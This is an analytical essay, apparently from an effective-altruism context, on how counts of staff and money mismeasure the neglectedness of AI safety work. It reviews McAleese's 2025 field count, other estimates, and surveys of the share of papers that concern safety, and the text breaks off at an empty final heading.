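# Why counts of people and money are a weak measure of neglectedness

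## How a count becomes a claim about marginal value

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources go to a problem. Effective altruists, who try to work out where a given amount of time or money does the most good, use it to choose between causes as different as malaria, factory farming and the risks of advanced AI. They reason that if few people work on a problem, its best opportunities are probably still open, so one more person would achieve more there than in a crowded field. This turns a count of people into a prediction about marginal value, which is what one more unit of a resource achieves given everything already committed. Much of the case for a career in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, is that the field is small, so a newcomer should achieve a lot.

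The ITN framework compares problems by importance (also called scale), tractability (also called solvability) and neglectedness. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. The framework stayed informal until late 2014, when Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the three factors a mathematical form in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*.

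### The formula

Someone choosing a problem wants to know how much good an extra person or dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, breaks it into three ratios and multiplies them:

good done / extra person or $ = (good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person or $)

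The ratios are, in order, scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is the value of progress on the problem. Solvability is the progress that a given percentage increase in resources would bring. In practice, 80,000 Hours estimates it by imagining that resources double. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one more person or dollar.

Let R stand for the resources already committed. One more person in a field of R people enlarges it by 1/R: 2 per cent in a field of 50, 0.02 per cent in a field of 5,000. Nothing else enters the neglectedness factor. The fifty may be brilliant or idle, they may duplicate each other's work, and the factor is still 1/50. So a raw count fixes it completely. (A raw count is an unweighted total of people, of dollars, or of full-time equivalents, where one equivalent is a person's full working time or several people's part-time work that adds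 up to it.)

To make the numbers manageable, 80,000 Hours converts them to a neglectedness score that falls by two points for every tenfold increase in resources. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8, one with 1,000 scores 6 and one with 10,000 scores 4. Annual spending is scored the same way, and when staff and spending give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, reasoning that it reflects where most of the resources are. By this method, factory farming, which receives under $100 million a year worldwide, is over 1,000 times more neglected than global health, which receives about $300 billion. This comparison of budgets does not by itself show what an additional dollar would achieve.

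It also matters whether R counts all past effort or only current effort. In Cotton-Barratt's essay, the value of an extra dollar of research is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, k measures tractability and z is all the money spent on the problem so far. The 80,000 Hours table instead uses present staff and annual spending. If a field grows at a steady rate, its accumulated effort is a fixed multiple of its current effort, and the multiple depends on the rate. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, a field that grows by 10 per cent a year has accumulated eleven years' worth of work at the current level, while one that grows by 50 per cent has accumulated only three. Two fields with the same headcount today can therefore differ almost fourfold in how much of the easy work is already done.

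Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and he thought that arriving at something so close to it was evidence for its robustness. That evidence depends on the assumption that puts the 1/z in his result, which is that an extra dollar's chance of producing the solution falls in proportion to 1/z. He argued for this assumption in earlier essays.

### Whether the terms cancel

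In *Against neglectedness*, Sacha Cooper (2017) objected that the formula is empty. When the three ratios are multiplied, the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources both cancel, leaving good done per extra person, which is where the calculation started. Cooper compared including the cancelled terms to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros.

Another objection was that if nobody has worked on a problem, R is zero and any contribution is an infinite percentage increase. Solvability then comes out as zero or undefined, which makes the problem look unsolvable. Cooper also disliked that the neglectedness factor depends on what other people gave earlier. For example, giving $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 is a 0.1 per cent increase, while giving $200 after $1,000,000 is a 0.02 per cent increase, so the larger gift scores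 lower.

Cooper reports in a footnote that 80,000 Hours saw a draft and replied that solvability is an elasticity, which is a ratio of proportional changes. The price elasticity of demand, for example, is the percentage change in sales for a one per cent change in price. (Strictly, solvability is a semi-elasticity, since only the resources are in proportional terms.) On this reading, the example of the two gifts is harmless, because one per cent more money means $1,000 for the first charity and $10,000 for the second, and the solvability factor reflects the difference. Cooper answered that calling solvability an elasticity does not fix the components.

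Cooper's critics have the stronger argument about cancellation. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the terms are supposed to cancel, because the aim is to estimate the good done per extra resource. Splitting the estimate helps because it replaces one question that nobody can answer with three that people can at least attempt, which adding dragons to the formula would not do. The same commenter accepted the point about zero but thought it rarely matters, because the formula suits small additions to an existing effort, and where no effort exists one can use absolute amounts instead of percentages. In practice, 80,000 Hours seldom has to deal with a zero, since it assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

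The objection is still partly right, because a product formula that is true by definition cannot be evidence that small fields offer high marginal value. If they do, the reason must be how solvability changes as a field grows.

### What the solvability factor has to absorb

The algebra is easiest to see in the notation of MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. Let X be progress on the problem. (They write W, for work, where R stands here.) Then

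dX/dR = (dX/%dR) × (1/R)

The left side, dX/dR, is the progress that one more unit of resources brings. On the right, dX/%dR is solvability, the progress per *proportional* increase in resources, and 1/R is neglectedness. Solvability equals R × dX/dR, so R cancels when the two factors are multiplied, and the equation holds whatever the relation between effort and progress. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that the product requires no assumptions and therefore gives no information about the prospects of future work.

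How marginal value varies with the count depends on the shape of that relation. Suppose returns are logarithmic, X = a log R, so that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. Solvability is then the constant a, whatever the size of the field, and marginal value is a/R, which is inversely proportional to the count, as people who use counts assume. Now suppose returns are linear. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, which costs about the same per load to haul away from start to finish. A crew of 100 is ten times less neglected than a crew of 10. But one per cent of the larger crew moves ten times as much trash as one per cent of the smaller, so solvability is ten times higher and the two differences cancel. An extra worker therefore adds the same value to either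 crew. MacAskill and colleagues remark that it is odd to think of a problem as growing more tractable merely because more people are working on it. They conclude that, intuitively, a high 1/R favours extra work only when returns diminish.

The solvability score therefore has to correct any error that the count introduces about marginal value. 80,000 Hours acknowledges relying on this correction. It usually scores only direct effort, meaning people and money consciously aimed at the problem, so its count for ageing leaves out a large body of relevant biomedical research. 80,000 Hours responds to the objection that this undercounts effort by arguing that, when a problem also receives a lot of indirect effort, doubling a small direct effort will not achieve much, so a lower solvability score offsets the inflated neglectedness score.

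That is correct as algebra, but it is hard to do in practice, because whoever assigns the solvability score has to know what the count omitted and roughly how much it matters. 80,000 Hours says that solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, and that scores for problems in need of new techniques usually rest on judgement calls. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) records that solvability was until then a qualitative rating, with no fixed relation to a percentage increase in anything, so the correction could not have worked even on paper. Anyone who still scores solvability by a general sense of how hard the problem is multiplies 1/R by a number that contains no R to offset it, and the count enters the answer uncorrected.

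### Three meanings of neglected

Some of the trouble comes from the word itself. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, collected three definitions from 80,000 Hours' own writing:

- More resources would allow people to carry out more of the promising interventions.
- You care about the cause much more than the rest of society does.
- Few people or dollars currently go to the problem.

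Defining neglectedness by the promising interventions still available comes close to stating marginal value directly, so it is clear why that definition matters, but it is also the hardest to observe. Society's level of concern and the number of people or dollars are easier to measure, and Oesterheld expected most people to use one of those in practice. But they matter only as proxies for the promising interventions that remain. Anyone who starts with a headcount must still convert it into an estimate of marginal value, which Oesterheld argues is difficult because the curve relating resources already invested to the value of the next dollar can vary in scale and shape.

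The definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody knew how to attack them. Antigravity was completely neglected by headcount, but it was not neglected at all if the test is whether promising interventions are left undone, since there were none.

One could avoid having to infer marginal value from a count by defining importance, tractability and neglectedness so exactly that their product is the expected value of extra work. Oesterheld grants that such definitions exist, but says they remove what made the factors useful as quick heuristics, and doubts that they describe what people actually do. That seems right, as the appeal of a headcount is that people can look it up without first estimating what it is supposed to indicate.

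### One hundred workers against one thousand

Two hypothetical problems are equally important and equally solvable. Solving either completely would do a million units of good, and doubling the effort on either would solve 10 per cent of it.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| People already at work | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share solved by a doubling | 10% | 10% |
| Increase from one extra person | 1% | 0.1% |
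| Share solved by one extra person | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Good done by one extra person | 1,000 units | 100 units |

The extra person does ten times as much good on problem A, and the whole of the difference comes from the first row.

The formula understates both results a little because it treats every part of a doubling as equally productive. A commenter on Cooper's essay illustrated this with a village whose residents receive cash transfers. Each resident has already received $2,000, and a further $1,000 would add 3 units of wellbeing. The formula gives 2.5, because it averages that $1,000 with the less useful $1,000 that would complete the doubling. With logarithmic returns, the formula understates A and B by the same proportion, about 30 per cent, so the ratio between them is still ten.

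A tenfold ratio is also only a two-point difference on the points scale, and 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three or less between two problems' total scores as a close call. A difference in solvability could easily cancel it. If doubling the effort on A would solve 1 per cent of the problem instead of 10, the two problems tie. Kwa argues that most problems worth considering fall within a hundredfold range of solvability. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable than the 10 per cent baseline would need about 1,000 times its present resources for an expected tenth of a solution, while one ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling. If Kwa is right, solvability could readily overturn a headcount ratio of ten but would be unlikely to overturn one of 10,000. The argument assumes logarithmic returns, however, a caveat included in the title.

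The factor of ten needs more than equal scale and equal solvability on a score sheet. 80,000 Hours is explicit about part of this: it holds that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, and that neglectedness is a good proxy only where other people have bad reasons for staying away. *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?* (2018), another Forum essay, goes further and expects a weak proxy wherever those other people are well informed and share one's values. Written out in full, the assumptions are these:

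1. The count is complete, so that 100 and 1,000 really are the numbers of people at work on A and B.
2. Outside work is negligible: people in adjacent fields, who help with a problem without counting as its workers, add too little to matter.
3. People are equal units, and the newcomer and everyone already there contribute the same amount of effort.
4. Returns are logarithmic, so that marginal value falls in proportion to 1/R.
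5. The count does not itself reflect value: the other 900 people did not choose B because it was the better place to work.

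## How AI safety workers are counted and where the counts go wrong

Comparing two fields by headcount assumes that the counts are accurate. One person, Stephen McAleese, produced the most detailed recent count for AI safety, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) do technical work, meaning research on how to test, understand and control AI systems, and that about 500 do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

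### From a list of organisations to a total

McAleese searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool. He then visited their websites himself and estimated each one's full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) from its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the names on them. Where only some of the staff worked on safety, he guessed the fraction. He calls the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess". His guesses add up to 645 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, including 620 at groups still active in 2025, and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45 organisations.

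The first published table listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether the two rows separated core staff from volunteers, and McAleese replied that it was a mistake. The corrected table has one row for Apart, with 30 FTEs. The rows in the corrected table add up to 629, or 604 at active groups, but the total at the bottom still shows the old 645.

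The correction barely changes the total, but it indicates how precise the individual rows are. McAleese has now given the same organisation counts of 10, 40 and 30. Errors of that size matter most in the largest rows, and ten organisations account for nearly half of the 604. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, and the AI company Anthropic has 40.

### Errors in both directions

A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted the staff of AI safety organisations, not the people who do safety work. Some of those staff do other things, which inflates the total, but the member expected the count to miss even more people who do safety work elsewhere. McAleese agreed that he was using the first number as a proxy for the second. He gave the example of a language-model researcher who divides the week between ordinary benchmarks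 and new alignment methods, and whom his count would leave out.

The same reader said the table undercounted his own centre, listing 10 technical FTEs when he estimated about 18. He also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The technical table includes one Chinese group, at Peking University. Another reader thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing, and McAleese replied that in his search he had never found the ones this reader named.

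The non-technical count drew the opposite complaint, that it was too high. The table gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI broadly, including its ethics and its links to the humanities. A member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, and expected the same problem with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Readers had already made this objection in 2022, when McAleese cut his estimate for Leverhulme from 10 to 5 and then to 4. A quarter of 25 is about six, so the centre's relevant staff may have hardly changed even though its entry grew sixfold, from 4 to 25.

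If the technical count is too low and the non-technical count too high, the total could still be about right, but it would be little help to someone choosing between the two kinds of work. On the published figures, one more person enlarges the non-technical field by 1/489 and the technical field by 1/604, so the two look almost equally neglected. If only a quarter of the non-technical staff counted, that field would have about 120 people and would look five times as neglected as the technical one. A quarter is surely too low for groups such as Pause AI, which campaigns only on AI safety, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on the guessed fractions.

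The tables also cover frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, unevenly. OpenAI is in both published tables, but Anthropic is only in the technical one, with no entry for policy or governance staff, and Elon Musk's xAI is in neither. The Leverhulme reader was therefore not quite accurate in asking why Google DeepMind was included when other companies were left out. The numbers for the companies that do appear also surprised readers, one of whom believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. McAleese explained that he had tried to include only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and accepted that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

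### Growth in the field and growth in the list

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the data in his 2022 count, and it predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He then counted 620, or 604 after the Apart correction, so the forecast was about 20 per cent too low. McAleese had also changed what he was counting, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the field grew faster than expected.

In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, and explicitly excluded short-term problems such as the safety of self-driving cars. His 2025 post doesn't define the term. When a reader asked about its scope, he said that it covered a variety of risks, including misuse, and that much of the work was on topics such as jailbreaks and robustness. The 2022 count also had an "other" category of about 80 independent researchers,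 academics and trainees, whom he found by going through everyone who had recently posted on a specialist forum. The 2025 tables have no such category, though he said he might add one. The later count is therefore broader in some ways and narrower in others, so the rise from 400 to 1,100 reflects these changes as well as real growth.

The figures for earlier years have also changed, and one reader noticed that the revisions were consistently upward. The count of technical researchers in 2016, for example, was below 50 in the 2022 data and above 100 in the 2025 data. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the true number today is probably 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current estimate.

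McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions. He had found more organisations, which supports the reader's suspicion, and he had changed how he estimated past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding to its present size, but in 2025 he gave it its present size from the start. DeepMind is therefore listed with 30 safety researchers in every year since its founding in 2010. The table's rows add up to 56 technical FTEs for 2015, more than half of them at DeepMind. Someone who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people doing such work, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Some of the upward revision therefore comes from the change in method, which weakens the inference that today's total is 50 to 100 per cent too low.

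Overstating the early years also makes growth look slower. The number of technical researchers grew by 28 per cent a year in the 2022 model and by 21 per cent in the 2025 model. This difference would affect any estimate of the field's accumulated effort. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, that effort equals about 4.6 years of work at the current level if growth is 28 per cent, and about 5.8 years if it is 21 per cent.

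### Other counts, and how far they are independent

Other people have made estimates too, which might seem to offer a check. The most carefully documented is by Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours. Hilton arrived at 400 FTEs, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000, by combining three methods:

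| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton adjusted all three methods to the same definitions, but their mean estimates of technical staff still differ threefold. He took the geometric mean across the methods, about 310 technical and 110 governance full-time equivalents, and rounded the total to 400.

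Hilton's 400 does not independently confirm McAleese's 400, because McAleese's figures are one of its three inputs. The AI Watch database also had gaps. A reader of the 2022 count could not find several well-known organisations in it, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. 80,000 Hours had used the same database for its previous estimate of 300.

Hilton explicitly excluded people still training for the field, people whose work reduces existential risk only indirectly, and engineers whose systems might be used in safety research but were not mainly designed for it. He separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles at about 800, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. Including them would have tripled the total.

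Excluding trainees matters more now than it did in 2023. Technical research fellowships were expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field. Many fellows do research while they train, so it is not obvious whether Hilton's count would exclude them.

No published count from 2026 lists the field organisation by organisation, as McAleese's does. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives the current 80,000 Hours figure, which is "a few thousand people" focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most cognitive work. Qureshi thinks McAleese's figure of 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. McAleese's tables also include the Ada Lovelace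 Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the social effects of AI more broadly, so that description is not quite right, but Qureshi's general point that the count misses people still holds.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similar range when a reader of his newsletter asked how many people work on each risk. Based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field, he was fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, but these were unpublished.

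A better estimate can look like growth. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* compares an estimate of 300 people in 2022 with the 1,100 and concludes that the number has clearly grown a lot. But 80,000 Hours had raised the 300 to 400 in December 2022, and Hilton explained that the estimate had improved, not that the number of researchers had changed notably. Starting from 400, the increase is 2.75-fold instead of almost fourfold. McAleese had no new data in early 2024, when a Forum user called Vaipan asked for an updated figure. He applied his growth rate of 28 per cent to the old total, which gives about 580, and said that the real number could be much higher because academic work had probably grown faster than new organisations had.

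Counts limited to AI companies have the same problem of definition. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. McAleese's tables list 110 FTEs at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined, including 25 at OpenAI, yet reports have put OpenAI's safety team at roughly 200. The gap could be an error, or it could come from different definitions of safety work. Alignment research, attempts to break a model before release, the removal of abusive users and policy work are different jobs, but a company can reasonably put all of them in one department.

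Counting roles is a way to avoid relying on organisations' names. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University did this for AI developers in the United States. It defined the job by the skills it requires and its direct contribution to building AI systems. It then trained a classifier to recognise the job in postings from 2010 to February 2026, and estimated the size of the workforce from employee profiles. A similar count of safety workers could find people at organisations that nobody had listed. It would still need a definition of safety work, and job titles may not show that a researcher spends two days a week on it.

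### How much the disagreement changes 1/R

The table below shows what the rival totals imply for one additional person, with the 80,000 Hours neglectedness score in the last column.

| Assumption | Total | Increase from one extra person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected technical count, plus a quarter of the non-technical count | 730 | 0.14% | 6.3 |
| McAleese's rounded total | 1,100 | 0.09% | 5.9 |
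| Technical count doubled, in case it is 100 per cent too low | 1,700 | 0.06% | 5.5 |
| "A few thousand", taken as 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.03% | 5.0 |

1/R falls by a factor of four between the first row and the last. If marginal value is proportional to 1/R, someone who accepts the lowest total should expect an extra person to do four times as much good as someone who accepts the highest total would. The range could be wider, since Todd's "thousands" could mean as many as 10,000, which scores 4.

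Hilton offered a reasonable defence of rough numbers. He spent about two days on his estimate and thought more work would not improve it enough to affect decisions, since fields of 300 and 400 people are both highly neglected. His argument holds on the scoring scale, where those two totals differ by only a quarter of a point. Even the fourfold range in the table comes to just over one point, which 80,000 Hours would still treat as a close call. Any of these totals is accurate enough for comparing AI safety with something as large as climate change.

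Comparisons with other fields need more care. Qureshi compares the few thousand people working on AI risks with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, and the more than 8,000 employees of the World Health Organization. Those figures cover all staff, including accountants and receptionists, whereas McAleese tried to count only the share of staff time that goes to safety. A commenter on McAleese's post cited 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in the UK, and another replied that those are not research jobs. Counting support staff on both sides would narrow the gap, perhaps by a factor of three if Hilton's very uncertain ratio is right, but AI safety would still be a much smaller field.

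The totals matter more when people ask how many workers would be enough. One commenter told Hilton that readers of the 80,000 Hours profile could not tell whether it was calling for the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later suggested a minimum of a few thousand, by analogy with projects such as the Human Genome Project. Using figures from a ChatGPT search, he estimated that the project had about 3,000 researchers. AI safety has roughly a third of that number by his own count, but may already have reached it by the 80,000 Hours estimate.

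### Counting money instead

Money comes in standard units and foundations often publish their grants, so spending might seem easier to measure than staff. Roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic total.

A total of grants leaves out safety workers whose salaries come from other sources. Companies pay their safety teams out of revenue and investment, and governments pay theirs out of public budgets. McAleese's tables list 110 FTEs at the four frontier companies and about 135 at public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Together these are more than a fifth of the field, and little or none of their pay would appear in a list of philanthropic grants. If McAleese undercounted the companies' staff, as several readers suspected,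 the missing share is larger.

Adding companies' safety spending to the total would require separating it from the cost of making products. This is difficult for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly. 80,000 Hours lists it among the technical approaches to safety, and also notes that developers use it to fine-tune most frontier models. It makes a model less likely to behave harmfully and also makes it a better product, so a company would pay for much of it even with no interest in catastrophic risk. An accountant could count the whole cost as safety spending, none of it, or only the part the company would not have spent without that interest. The last option is closest to what a measure of neglectedness needs, but it requires knowing how much the company would have spent anyway.

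Information security raises the same difficulty. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from people who might misuse it and protects a valuable asset from competitors. Safety research also relies on work the company has already paid for. An interpretability team may study a model that was expensive to train, and the team's budget could include a share of that expense or only the team's own salaries and computing time.

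Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money going into making AI systems more powerful. That may well be true of salaries for dedicated safety staff, but a broader definition would give a larger figure even if no one did any more work. If counting fine-tuning and security raised the estimate of safety spending tenfold, the neglectedness score for spending would fall by two points, more than the whole range in the table of headcounts.

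## Work in adjacent fields that the count leaves out

Counts of staff and money cover only resources that someone has assigned to AI safety. People in adjacent fields can also reduce a problem while working on something else, but R leaves them out, so the problem looks more neglected than it is.

AI safety has several large adjacent fields. Robustness researchers study whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or designed to fool it. Academic interpretability researchers study how a model reaches its answers, often because a regulator or customer wants an explanation. Verification researchers prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Computer security specialists build isolated environments that software should not be able to escape, which AI developers need for testing models that might misbehave. Legal scholars and social scientists study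 liability and regulation, which affect how much a careless developer stands to lose. Most of these people would do the same work even if nobody worried about an AI catastrophe.

Companies also work on the reliability of their own products. A commenter on the 2020 Effective Altruism Forum essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics. The models failed on unfamiliar images, so the commenter's team had to build more models to catch outliers and check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. The commenter thought every major company deploying machine learning was struggling with similar problems and had a strong commercial reason to solve them.

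### A relevance-weighted total

One way to include this work is to count each adjacent field at a discount:

relevance-weighted total = core workers + (size of field 1 × its relevance) + (size of field 2 × its relevance) + …

Relevance is the share of a field's work that bears on the problem. Someone who is both a core worker and a member of an adjacent field, such as a university professor with a safety lab, should count only as a core worker.

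Take an invented case with 600 core workers and 10,000 adjacent researchers, 5 per cent of whose work is relevant. The adjacent researchers count as 500 workers, so the total is 1,100. (It matches McAleese's total for technical and non-technical staff only by coincidence.) One more person now enlarges the field by 0.09 per cent instead of 0.17 per cent, so 1/R falls by a factor of about 1.8. The result depends heavily on the relevance figure:

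| Relevance of the 10,000 | Weighted total | Increase from one extra person | 1/R falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 0.17% | 1 |
| 1% | 700 | 0.14% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1,100 | 0.09% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 2,600 | 0.04% | 4.3 |

80,000 Hours lowers a problem's solvability score when the problem receives a lot of indirect effort. Anyone who uses the weighted total has to leave out that reduction to avoid correcting for the same people twice.

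*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tried to estimate the relevance figure for academic computer science. Its author put the number of academics working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and split their work into two kinds, making systems more capable and making present systems safe. Some capabilities work also helps with present-day safety, and some present-day safety work carries over to the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. This gives:

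relevance = (capabilities share × overlap with present-day safety × carry-over) + (present-day safety share × carry-over)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of AI research is on capabilities and a tenth of that overlaps with present-day safety, while another 5 per cent of AI research is directly on present-day safety. If a tenth of all this safety work carries over, 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 per cent of AI research is relevant, and 90,000 academics count as 1,260 people. The essay then cut the value of adjacent work by 80 per cent, on the assumption that people contribute less to a problem they are not trying to solve, which leaves about 250 people.

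Carry-over multiplies both terms, so doubling it doubles the answer, and setting it to zero removes academia from the total. The author was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable, at least of the same order as the dedicated safety community's, but had low confidence in any particular number and told readers to put in their own.

### How much research concerns safety

More recent work has measured how much research concerns safety by counting papers rather than people. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, uses the broadest definition, which covers any research focused on getting AI systems to do what they are meant to do in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness, explainability and biased outputs, but leaves out most research on privacy and public policy. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand.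 ETO used the sample to choose automatic labelling rules with a precision of at least 74 per cent, then trained a classifier on the labels those rules produced. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 per cent of all AI research.

Other estimates cover smaller bodies of research. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords, and counted discrimination, harmful content and factual errors as safety topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out safety and reliability papers from the generative AI research of five companies and six American universities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) filtered conference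 papers by keyword and then used a language model to check the matches.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses the narrowest definition. It counts only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts work on the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. Silva had language models classify the papers from their titles and abstracts.

| Estimate | Research searched | Safety papers | Share |
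|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences, 2025 | over 2,000 | about 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
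| Silva | The same ten, 2025 only | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The shares are hard to compare because their denominators differ. ETO's broad definition gives a smaller percentage than Silva's narrow one because ETO divides by everything written about AI in English, including a vast literature on medical applications, whereas Silva divides by papers at a few selective conferences. Similar shares can also cover different kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller's figure is close to Silva's, but of the 1,882 papers they had called safety that Silva matched, only 27 per cent met Silva's narrower definition. Silva classed nearly a third as reliability and another third as having no safety, ethics or reliability focus.

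The estimates do show that much of this work happens outside the organisations McAleese listed. ETO's three most prolific institutions for 2019 to 2024 are Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, none of which appears in his tables. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, contributed to 93 articles. Even under a definition about as narrow as Silva's, only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 have a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Some links are easy to miss, so the true numbers of linked papers are probably higher, but most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the dedicated organisations.

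The omission is smaller when measured in people rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, which is close to the 10,000 in the invented example, but only 1,233 of them wrote more than one paper in the set. Someone who publishes one robustness paper in six years does far less safety work than a full-time safety researcher, so a low relevance figure is reasonable even before considering whether the paper helps.

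### Whether adjacent work reaches the hard problems

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* supported its model with a list of useful ideas from outside the safety community. These included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. The essay also noted that transparency, a popular academic subject, was a core mechanism in six of eleven then-current proposals for aligning advanced AI.

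A commenter named Buck thought that alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people with other goals will not help much with its core problems. He noted that the essay listed nine academic contributions from about two decades and then called two results from the safety community in 2019 alone more significant. Another commenter said it would be strange to call animal welfare crowded because many academics study animals, even though some of what they learn is relevant to farming and sentience.

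Other commenters gave reasons to discount particular fields. Verification can show that a program meets a specification, but nobody can yet write a formal specification for "doesn't manipulate us", so one reader expected verification to help little until safety researchers had worked out what to specify. The commenter from the radiology clinics, who otherwise considered much safety work far from neglected, thought that over 90 per cent of explainability research revealed little about how models work internally. Much of it aims to increase users' trust, and a plausible picture can do that even if it describes the model inaccurately.

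Incentives might lead researchers in adjacent fields to avoid the hardest problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that work on AI risks tends to go where regulation requires it, where it makes products more attractive, and where harms are easy to identify and progress is likely. In their view, this is why so few papers study addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills, but the same reasoning applies to deception by advanced systems, which is also hard to observe. In Silva's data on conference papers, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers concern control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Companies and safety organisations publish much of their work outside conferences, so 28 understates the total effort on those subjects.

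Commercial motives can favour some kinds of safety work. Strauss and colleagues found that company research is increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while only 4 per cent of companies' papers deal with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. Commercial incentives may therefore lead companies to fund a good deal of alignment work while neglecting misuse in medicine, so a single relevance figure for "industry" would be wrong for at least one of these areas.

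### Why nobody agrees on the weights

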